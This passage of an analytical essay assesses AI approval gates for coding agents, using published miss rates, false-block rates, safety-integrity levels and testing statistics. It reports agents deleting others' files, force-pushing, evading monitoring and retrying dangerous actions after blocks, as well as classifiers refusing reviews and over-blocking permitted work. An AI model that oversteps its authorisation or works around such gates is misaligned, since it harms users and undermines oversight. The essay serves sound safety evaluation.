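Whether the original misses should count against the gate is debatable. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of those actions, and it seems harsh to fault a classifier for failing to enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. But the colleague whose files disappear suffers the same loss whatever the reason. Anthropic also instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, which would justify a block when the user hasn't said whose files they mean. Plant engineers would call this a specification fault, like a shutdown system with no trip point set. It is still a systematic failure, and the remedy is to write the missing rule.

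The gates probably did better with the added sentences than they would in real use, because Yang and colleagues derived those sentences from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the right limits themselves, and would sometimes leave one out or get one wrong.

Two kinds of error remained even with complete rules. In one, the classifier couldn't connect a command to the rule. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result, which Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold from their classifiers. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, the miss rate on job cancellations was 60 percent without the tool results and 4 percent with them. The other error was specific to Codex, whose reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly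 authorised and medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible.

### Recognising danger and recognising permission

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were also errors about consent, like the force-push after "Clean up the PR". In others, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one.

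Models do much better when they only have to judge whether an action has a dangerous property. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 24 models on 2,643 invented tool calls, using rules such as "permanently deletes data". Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes such a gate. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight best models detected 85 to 90 percent of the hazards but interrupted 12 to 32 percent of the harmless actions. Interruptions were common because each action had to pass 23 rules. One model, Jev 1.14, wrongly matched a rule only 2.5 percent of the time but still interrupted 31 percent of harmless actions. When the rules included examples of what did and didn't count, its detection rate rose from 89 to 98 percent and its interruptions fell to 5 percent.

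Strong models can also judge whether an action is permitted when the authorisation is written down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each operation fixed, down to the amount and the recipient, and changed only the evidence about who had authorised it. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee holds delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. Two of the eight systems tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, correctly judged all 160 cases, half of which were permitted and half forbidden.

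Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, allowed every permitted operation and also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund contains no violent or hateful language whether or not somebody authorised it. Other evidence also suggests that text safety transfers poorly to tool calls:

- *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, as a judge of agents' actions. It missed 15 percent of a curated set of violations and blocked 9 percent of harmless actions, and it did much worse on prompt injections.
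- In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier trained to spot injected text wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, including ordinary file writes and emails, when the system applied it to every type of action.
- *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar split inside the agents' own models, which sometimes refused a harmful request in words and attempted the forbidden tool call anyway.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, examined a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. They found 705 that every scanner had rated clean but that told the agent to download a script and run it at once. The scanners had correctly found no malice, but many organisations forbid this action whoever wrote the script, so a clean rating does not establish that a particular company permits it. A single publisher accounts for 506 of the 705 skills, and Taneja and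 Weber work for a company that sells a control for such actions.

### Effects that the command does not reveal

Some errors concern a command's hidden effects rather than consent. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains, and these might delete temporary files or the entire source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that has the same request and command. They ran auto mode's procedure with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they didn't test the product Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 63 percent of the dangerous tasks with the gate and 72 percent without it.

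A stricter classifier would not have solved this. When Wu and colleagues gave their own approver the full conversation but no information about what each command would do, harm fell to 18 percent, but the approver blocked 62 percent of the harmless twins. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the approver a report of what had changed. Harm fell to 8 percent, and the approver blocked 1 percent of the harmless twins.

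An agent in normal use proposes only a few of the calls it could make, so these tests miss most of the decisions a gate could face. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 97 everyday tasks, such as updating a rent payment, and tested five protective systems on calls that the tasks did not need. Weighted by the harm each call could do, auto mode allowed about 30 percent of these calls, while the other four systems, in their standard versions, allowed between 8 and 13 percent. A list of the tools each task requires, with no limits on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36 percent.

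This measures excess permission, and many of the calls would have been harmless, such as checking an account balance. Auto mode also had the lowest rate of wrongful refusals among the five, blocking only 1 to 3 percent of the calls that a task allowed. Its agent refused to issue some calls, so Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on the rest, a smaller set than they had for the others.

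### When a low miss rate means a broken gate

A classifier that fails to answer looks very safe in a test that counts only misses, because a missing verdict stops the action. Yang and colleagues saw this when they replaced Claude Code's classifier model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused to perform the second step every time. False blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. Stronger models did not improve the results for the other two products.

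Jing and colleagues found the same effect with a small model that had to return its review in a set structure. In one run, the gate blocked all 80 forbidden operations, 58 of them because the model's answer was unreadable, and allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. When software forced the answers into a valid format, the gate allowed 71 of the permitted operations and still blocked all 80 forbidden ones. A miss rate should therefore be reported with the false-block rate from the same test and the number of reviews that failed.

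### How people review the same prompts

The obvious alternative to a classifier is a person who approves each action. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and concludes that many click without reading. The percentage alone can't prove this, because if 97 percent of the prompts were for harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, however, which suggests they pay more attention to rarer and larger decisions.

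Other research supports the idea that attention wears off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) drew on interviews and other evidence from software practitioners, and found that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents, a task similar to approving commands but not the same. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65 percent became more lenient, and they also examined the code less closely.

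Even attentive users may lack the information they need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A careful reader of such a prompt has only the command to judge by, as does a classifier that receives nothing else.

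Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. They worked on programming tasks in a prepared environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not that the subject was permission prompts. Partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's totals imply the following overlap:

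| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. A tester checking everything that the classifier allowed would have caught only six more commands. Testers refused 5 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed and 15 percent of those it caught. Because their errors overlap more than independent errors would, a person checking what the classifier allows may add less protection than would be expected from their separate error rates.

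The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for small flaws in the experiment to explain, but the result has limits. Anthropic paid for the study and was about to make auto mode the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and people protecting their own production database might read more carefully. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and classifiers are best at catching that kind, whereas the actions in the tests with vague requests were wrong only because of whose property they affected. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the classifier in this experiment.

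The people in this comparison also face a long stream of mostly pointless prompts, so it doesn't show how well they would do with three prompts in 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex. Approving prompts is also only one way to supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

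The programmer Simon Willison, who is not involved in either product, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the planted commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The difference held at every level of severity.

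Unlike the experiment, these figures come from real sessions with real consequences. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can be compared as risks per session only if the monitoring flags both modes equally often. Suppose it flagged 30 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 100 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 1.9 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 2.4 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, so manual approval would be safer. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates.

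Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so those who followed the advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, making it look worse than it is. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, because auto mode lets an agent work for longer and a longer session has more chances to go wrong. "Manual" is also a loose label, because many users had written broad allow rules, and in many of these sessions nobody may have seen the harmful command before it ran.

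## From a tolerable rate of harm to a permitted miss rate

Whether an 11 percent miss rate is acceptable depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous and how much harm its owner can accept. Plant engineers first decide how often an accident may happen, then estimate how often the plant will need its safety function, and from those two figures calculate how often the function may fail. The same calculation can give the permitted miss rate for an approval classifier.

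### The budget

For an agent with a gate, the expected number of harmful events a day is:

harm rate = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*(1 − *m*)) × *L*

*N* is the number of actions the agent proposes per day, *p* the share of them that are dangerous, *c* the gate's coverage and *m* its miss rate. The gate stops a share *c*(1 − *m*) of the dangerous actions, so the bracket is the share that get past it, either because they bypass the gate or because it misses them. *L* is the chance that the other protections, such as backups or a blocked network, also fail. It must be measured on the actions the gate lets through, where those protections may fail more often than usual.

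Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that each dangerous action would cause a severe event if it ran, and that only the gate could prevent it. Without the gate, the company would have one severe event a day, or about 3,650 in ten years. If it tolerates one in ten years, the gate must provide a risk reduction factor of about 3,650. If the gate checks every action, the permitted miss rate is therefore 1 in 3,650, or about 0.027 percent.

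In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier missed 11 percent of them, which is a risk reduction factor of about 9. At that miss rate, the company would have a severe event every nine days, or about 400 in the ten years in which it tolerates only one.

The assumptions matter a great deal, as the permitted miss rates for other values show (still with 10,000 actions a day, full coverage and no other protection):

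| Share of actions that are dangerous | One event a month tolerated | One a year | One in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.33% | 0.027% | 0.0027% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | No gate needed | 27% | 2.7% |

An 11 percent miss rate is good enough only towards the lower left of the table, where dangerous actions are very rare or the company can tolerate frequent harm.

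Low coverage can make the classifier's quality almost irrelevant. If 10 percent of dangerous actions skip the gate, even a perfect classifier reduces the number that get through by a factor of only 10. At the 64 percent coverage that Ji and colleagues measured, the maximum reduction is a factor of 2.8. To reach a factor of 3,650, the company would have to route more than 99.97 percent of dangerous actions through the gate, even if the classifier missed none of them.

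The company could also change the other terms. With an 11 percent miss rate, its remaining protections would have to stop all but one in 400 of the dangerous actions that the gate allows. It could make dangerous proposals rarer, for example by stating the limits of each job, which eliminated unauthorised proposals in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The number of actions, however, is likely to rise. Anthropic reports that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more code changes. If their agents' actions rise in proportion, so does the harm at any given miss rate.

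A budget must also specify whether it applies to each customer or to the vendor. If a vendor has a thousand customers like this one and each has a severe event once in ten years, every customer is within its own limit, but the vendor's product is involved in a hundred severe events a year.

### How common dangerous actions are

The share of dangerous actions is the least certain number in the budget. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 80 of the example's daily actions would be irreversible, so assuming one dangerous action a day means assuming that one in 80 of them is a mistake or worse. But a model classified the calls, Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or simulated, and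 a reversible action can still do serious damage before anyone reverses it.

Another estimate comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real programming sessions. Around 2 percent contained severe evasion of monitoring, such as merging code without authorisation. If every session has 100 actions and each of the bad sessions contains one such act, the rate is one action in 5,000. But many of these acts would never cause a severe event, and some sessions may contain several of them. A company could easily be wrong about its own rate by a factor of ten, and its permitted miss rate would then be wrong by the same factor.

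The rarity of dangerous actions also means that most blocks are mistakes. With Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4 percent, the example company would average about 40 false blocks and 0.89 correct ones a day, so about one block in 46 would be right. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the 0.4 percent comes from Anthropic's March test, in which the miss rate on real dangerous actions was 17 percent.

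Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the precision. With *f* for the false-block rate, it is:

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Published tests usually hide this effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or malfunctioning agents in records of their tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. Abbasi and colleagues then trained a detector that ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88 percent of the time. When they assumed that 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same error rates, about 80 percent of its alerts would be correct on a test set that was half attacks.

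Precision also depended on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. Changing only that proportion moved precision between 4 and 12 percent. These detectors review sessions after they finish, so the figures don't apply to a gate, but the formula does.

OpenAI's snapshot of Codex is consistent with the same pattern. The reviewer denied seven of 720 requests. In OpenAI's test on requests that staff had approved, the reviewer denied 0.9 percent. At that rate it would wrongly deny six or seven of 720 requests, so false blocks alone could account for all seven.

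A gate with low precision can still be useful. The example gate is worth having if a severe event does more than about 45 times as much harm as a false block. A false block often leads only to a retry, while a severe event might destroy a production database. But low precision limits what people can do with the blocks. Someone who reviews 41 blocks a day to find the one that matters has the same tedious job as a user clicking through permission prompts.

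### Why the SIL column matters

The example gate has one demand a day, which puts it in the high-demand column. It misses 0.11 dangerous actions a day, or about 0.0046 an hour, which is about 460 times the SIL 1 ceiling of 0.00001 an hour. A vendor who instead read the 11 percent miss rate as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) would find it just outside the band for SIL 1, and might wrongly conclude that a slightly better classifier would qualify.

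Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* uses machinery to illustrate the problem. A safety function that fails once in ten demands allows one accident in ten years if demands come once a year, but about one per shift if they come every hour. The two columns are equivalent only when demands come about once every 10,000 hours, a little more than a year.

The choice of column also changes the requirement. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) calculates the requirement for a valve that releases gas to a flare, with a mechanical backup and a tolerated event frequency of once in 10,000 years. The shutdown function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2) at two demands a year and 0.0005 (SIL 3) at twenty. The permitted frequency of failure per hour (PFH) is the same at both rates because it depends only on how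 often the event may happen.

The two columns are further apart for the example company. Its miss rate of 0.027 percent, read as a PFD, is SIL 3. One event in ten years is about 0.000011 an hour, slightly too frequent even for SIL 1. The company could therefore describe the same gate as SIL 3 or as below SIL 1. An advertised level means little unless the vendor also gives the demand rate it assumed.

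Specialists disagree about which measure to use when demands are frequent. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, IEC 61511 allows either measure without explaining how to choose. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* argues for using the PFD or the hazard rate at both low and high demand, and keeping the PFH for functions that operate continuously. The hazard rate is how often a demand arrives and the function fails. It is the clearest figure for a gate because it is what the company wants to limit.

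Multiplying demands per hour by the miss rate gives this hazard rate directly, but treating the result as a PFH is fair only under certain conditions:

- **A miss leads to the event.** A valve can break and be repaired before anyone needs it, so Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, treat the PFH as an upper limit on the frequency of hazardous events. A classifier can only miss when there is something to miss, so its failures and its hazards coincide, provided that no other layer steps in.
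- **Both numbers describe the same actions.** The 11 percent comes from clearly dangerous commands. If the one demand a day is usually a vague request to tidy up shared files, the true figure could be several times higher.
- **Retries count as demands.** An agent that rephrases a blocked command five times has made six demands.

Even then, the conversion can rule a gate out but cannot qualify it. The PFD and PFH targets concern random hardware failures, as Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* explains, but a classifier's misses are systematic.

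### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

A company that finds its miss rate too high can make the gate stricter. The two steps of Anthropic's classifier show the cost. For the example company, the March error rates would mean:

| | False blocks a day | Severe events a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 850 | 24 |
| Both steps | 40 | 62 |

Switching off the reasoning step would prevent 38 severe events a year but add about 300,000 false blocks, or roughly 7,800 for each event prevented. If each false block causes a one-minute delay, that is 130 hours of delay per event prevented, which might be worthwhile for a company with a valuable production database. But the remaining 24 events a year would still be about 240 times the tolerated rate.

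In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson established a limit to what any adjustment can achieve. Suppose a designer could list every input the gate might receive, and knew how common each one was among dangerous actions and among harmless ones. The first frequency divided by the second is the input's likelihood ratio, so an input with a ratio of 200 is 200 times as common among dangerous actions as among harmless ones. The best gate blocks the inputs with the highest ratios first and continues down the list until the miss rate falls to the permitted level. Any other gate with the same miss rate must allow some inputs from higher up the list and block some from lower down, so it blocks more harmless actions.

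Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. *What Can Be Enforced?*, by Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University, applies this curve to gates for agents. No rule, combination of models or added software that uses the same information can get below the curve. Real classifiers may not be optimal, so a company that adds a second classifier to read the same conversation may get closer to the curve, but cannot get below it.

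Giving the gate more information can lower the whole tradeoff curve between harm and false blocks. Wu and colleagues reduced both by giving their approver reports of each command's effects. A stricter threshold could not have reduced both. If two situations look identical to the gate and only one is dangerous, the gate has to treat them alike unless it gets information that distinguishes them.

A gate's requirement should therefore be a point on this curve, such as a miss rate of at most 5 percent with false blocks of at most 10 percent. Test reports often instead give the area under a related curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. Ray points out that this area does not determine the error rates at the threshold in use. Two classifiers can have equal areas even though one is much worse at the very low miss rates that a safety function needs.

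### From single actions to whole sessions

Users tend to care whether a session ends in harm, and a long session gives the gate many chances to miss. Ray writes *q* for the chance that an action is dangerous, β for the miss rate and *H* for the number of actions in a session. If every action is independent of the others, the chance of at least one harmful action is:

1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*

Suppose the example company's 10,000 actions come from 100 sessions of 100 actions each. With *q* at one in 10,000 and β at 11 percent, each session has a 0.11 percent chance of harm. A single agent that ran all day and took all 10,000 actions would have about a 10 percent chance of causing harm.

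By this formula, the risk is much higher for an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions. If every attempt is dangerous, *q* is 1, and an 11 percent miss rate gives a 30 percent chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. That chance rises to 50 percent with six attempts and 90 percent with twenty. When a user is present, Claude Code hands control back after three blocks in a row, which limits the number of attempts.

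Independence is a convenient assumption that real agents don't satisfy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls it a useful null model that experiments haven't confirmed. It found evidence that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Errors by the checking system cluster too. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak information, with a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of calls. If the flags were independent, about 69 percent of sessions would have had at least one, but only 59 percent did because the flags were concentrated in certain sessions.

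Clustering changes who suffers the misses but leaves the average number a day the same, so the budget formula still holds. A company could meet its budget overall while one user, who habitually gives vague instructions, has most of the accidents. The gate will also tend to block a command again if the agent repeats it, so the 90 percent figure above is too high for simple repetition and more realistic for an agent that tries something different each time.

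A designer can avoid assuming independence by dividing the budget equally among the *H* actions in a session. If the chance of harm in a session must not exceed δ, a miss rate of δ/*H* is low enough, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The example company has about 365,000 sessions in ten years and tolerates one harmful one, so δ is about 0.0000027. With 100 actions per session, the permitted miss rate is 0.0000027 percent, which is 10,000 times stricter than the 0.027 percent in the original budget.

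The δ/*H* rule is stricter because it allows for every action being dangerous, whereas the budget assumes that one in 10,000 is. A company with good evidence about its base rate of dangerous actions can use the budget's looser figure. Ray also shows that a designer can avoid dividing by *H* by calibrating the gate on whole sessions, but this requires representative sessions.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that equal shares give the strongest guarantee when the designer knows only the total budget and each step's guarantee holds whatever happened before it. The advantage is small. With a 10 percent budget over two steps, equal shares guarantee a success rate of 90.25 percent, compared with 90.09 percent for shares of 9 and 1 percent. An equal division isn't always best, and if one step is much harder to judge than the other, giving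 it more of the budget may work better in practice. In a session where three commands out of 100 touch a production system, a designer would probably want to treat those three differently.

### Separate budgets for different kinds of harm

The example has counted only severe events, but agents propose many more actions that would do minor damage. Anthropic graded flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm such as leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that every safety-critical field ties its reliability requirements to consequences. Nuclear engineers, for instance, calculate the frequency of failures as well as the expected health effects and economic losses.

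With assumed frequencies for three levels of harm, the example company's budget might look like this:

| Harm if the action runs | Proposed | Tolerated | Permitted miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An hour of lost work | 20 a day | 2 a day | 10% |
| Production data deleted | 1 a day | 1 in 10 years | 0.027% |
| All source code leaked | 1 a year | 1 in 1,000 years | 0.1% |

The worst harm doesn't have the strictest permitted miss rate here because the agent so rarely proposes actions that would cause it. It is also the only harm listed that belongs in the low-demand column of the SIL table.

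A single miss rate for all three would be misleading. A gate that caught every minor action and missed every serious one would have an overall miss rate of about 5 percent. That looks better than 11 percent, but there would be a disaster every day. This error is easy to make with test sets, because minor overreach is easier to collect than serious harm and will dominate any average. If a vendor reports one figure for 52 or 1,000 dangerous actions, the customer cannot fill in the second and third rows.

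Separate budgets also require separate thresholds. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false block, the gate should block whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in 11. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to one in 10,001. The reviewer in Codex already does something like this when it approves a poorly authorised action because the damage would be small. Whether that is sensible depends on how well the reviewer estimates the damage, since errors in that estimate are another source of misses.

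### What the agent does after a block

All of these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but a block changes what the agent does next. It may give up, try a safe alternative or try another dangerous action. Suppose that after each block there is a chance *r* that the agent makes a new dangerous attempt, and that each attempt faces the same miss rate *m*. The chance that one eventually gets through is *m* / (1 − *r*(1 − *m*)). For a classifier with a miss rate of 11 percent in testing, that chance is 11 percent if the agent never tries again, 20 percent if it tries again half the time, and 55 percent if it does so nine times in ten.

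Ray proves that no amount of testing on sessions recorded without a gate can determine how many harmless actions a gate will wrongly block. The proof compares two systems over two steps. In both, the first action is dangerous with probability *q*, and the second is always harmless if the gate allows the first, so these recordings would look identical. But after a block, the first system proposes a harmless action, while the second proposes a dangerous one with probability *p*. The classifier can't distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones in either system, so a gate that must prevent all harm has to block the first action every time. It can then allow the first system's next action but must block the second system's. If *p* and *q* are both 10 percent, the gate wrongly blocks 0.9 harmless actions per session in the first system and 1.8 in the second.

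The best rule in such a setting depends on the rest of the session as well as the current action. In Ray's analysis, the gate should block when λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) is at least Γ. Here *p* is the chance that the current action is dangerous, λ is the penalty for harm and *w* is the penalty for blocking something harmless. Γ is how much worse the rest of the session is expected to go after a block than after an approval. If blocking tends to provoke another dangerous attempt, Γ is positive and the gate should block only at a higher *p* than if Γ were zero.

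A gate also performs better when it takes earlier decisions into account. In a small model of an agent that retries, with a 5 percent limit on harm, Ray calculated an expected cost of 0.551 for a gate that used the whole history and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold.

Ray also measured the effect by running an agent with and without a gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which attackers have planted instructions in the content the agent reads. The agent used a small model with 7 billion parameters. Each condition had 949 sessions:

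| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate cut successful attacks by a factor of 11, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's improvement was not statistically significant. The agent was also weak, completing only a quarter of its tasks to begin with, so it may have been easier to disrupt, or less able to find a way around a block, than commercial agents.

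In a separate comparison of 389 matched sessions, the lighter gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it. The stricter gate prevented 34, and five others succeeded only with it. Ray attributes these new successes to the agent changing its behaviour after a block. But if the agent's output varies randomly between runs, some of these attacks would have succeeded on a second run without any gate, so the numbers alone don't show how many attacks blocking causes.

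More capable models also respond to blocks in different ways. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that predicts the consequences of each action, returns risky actions to the agent for revision and checks the revised version. On digital office work, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models. With the gate, the models also processed about six times as much text on the office work and three times as much on the household tasks.

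To fill in the budget for a real deployment, a company would therefore have to run its own agent with the gate on, keep tracking each session after the gate first blocks an action, and count the harmful actions that eventually ran.

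## How much testing a low miss rate needs

The example company needs a gate with a miss rate of 0.027 percent. To show that it achieves this, a gate must be tested on dangerous actions, because only a dangerous action can be missed. Published tests contain few dangerous actions.

### What 52 examples establish

Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate on real actions comes from nine misses out of 52. If those 52 were a random sample of the dangerous actions that agents propose, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 8 to 30 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated tests. For the example company, which has one dangerous action a day, a miss rate of 8 to 30 percent means about 30 to 110 severe events a year.

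The false-block rate is known much more precisely because harmless actions are plentiful. Forty false blocks in 10,000 calls give an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

The fast filter's 6.6 percent miss rate corresponds to 3.4 of the 52 actions, which isn't a whole number. The rate may be an average over several runs. If so, the 17 percent may also be an average, and nine misses would be only the nearest whole number. The interval extends up to 16 percent for three misses and 19 percent for four, so the test doesn't establish that the fast filter alone would stay under the 10 percent limit for low-demand SIL 1.

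Anthropic explains that the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt. A larger sample of ordinary traffic adds few dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, Anthropic's sample of 10,000 real calls would contain about one.

Synthetic cases are easier to produce. With 1,000 synthetic data leaks, the interval around the 5.7 percent miss rate runs only from about 4 to 7 percent, but it applies to synthetic leaks. Adding more of them would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the miss rate on real overreach.

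### How long a clean run has to be

The shortest test that can support a low miss rate is one in which the gate misses nothing. If the true miss rate is *m* and the dangerous demands are independent, the chance that the gate catches *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To rule out a miss rate of *m* or worse with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs a run so long that such a gate would complete it at most one time in 20:

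(1 − *m*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*) ≈ 3/*m*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the example company, it gives:

| Miss rate to rule out | Dangerous demands, none missed | All actions, if 1 in 10,000 is dangerous | Time at 10,000 actions a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 | 1 month |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million | 8 years |
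| 0.027% | 10,900 | 109 million | 30 years |

The last row follows from the company's tolerance. To show that something happens less than once in ten years, the company has to watch for thirty years without seeing it.

A gate that only just meets its target will usually fail this test. If the true miss rate is 0.05 percent, half the 0.1 percent target, the gate has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 2,995 demands. To have a 90 percent chance, it needs a true miss rate of about 0.0035 percent, roughly 28 times lower than the target. The tester could allow one miss, but the test would then need about 4,700 demands. Allowing two would take about 6,300.

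Ruling out a poor gate is much quicker. A gate that misses 11 percent of dangerous demands will, on average, make its first mistake on the ninth, and has a 97 percent chance of failing the 29-demand test in the first row.

A vendor can collect evidence faster than a single customer can. A thousand companies like this one would generate 1,000 dangerous demands a day, enough for the last row of the table in 11 days. But the vendor would have to find those 1,000 among ten million actions, including the ones that the gate allowed and nobody noticed. The result would also be an average across all customers, some of whom might have far higher miss rates than others.

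### The older argument about software

Engineers debated this question for aircraft software long before approval classifiers existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They defended this requirement as reasonable because it means about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, but they argued that nobody could show that complex software met it.

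Engineers can often test a physical structure at a few loads and infer how it behaves in between. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this doesn't work for software, because failures come from particular combinations of events and a tiny change in the input can change the output completely.

Fixing the faults found in testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and 130th failures. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, or from 22 to 71 times the estimated mean time to failure. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. Those that remain take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

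In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would take an expected 1.14 million years of testing to fail once, or 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at the same time.

The gate's target is far less demanding. Butler and Finelli apply the term "ultrareliability" to fewer than one failure in ten million hours, whereas the example company tolerates one in about 88,000 hours. They also identify an exception to their own argument that fits the gate well. If *R* is the time one test takes, *K* the number of inputs per hour in use, *t* the length of the mission and *P* the permitted chance of failure during it, the expected time until a test reveals a failure is approximately:

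*D* = *RKt* / *P*

A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second needs an enormous number of tests. For a system that receives one input a month, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli doubted that a low input rate would help much, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to determine whether each answer is right.

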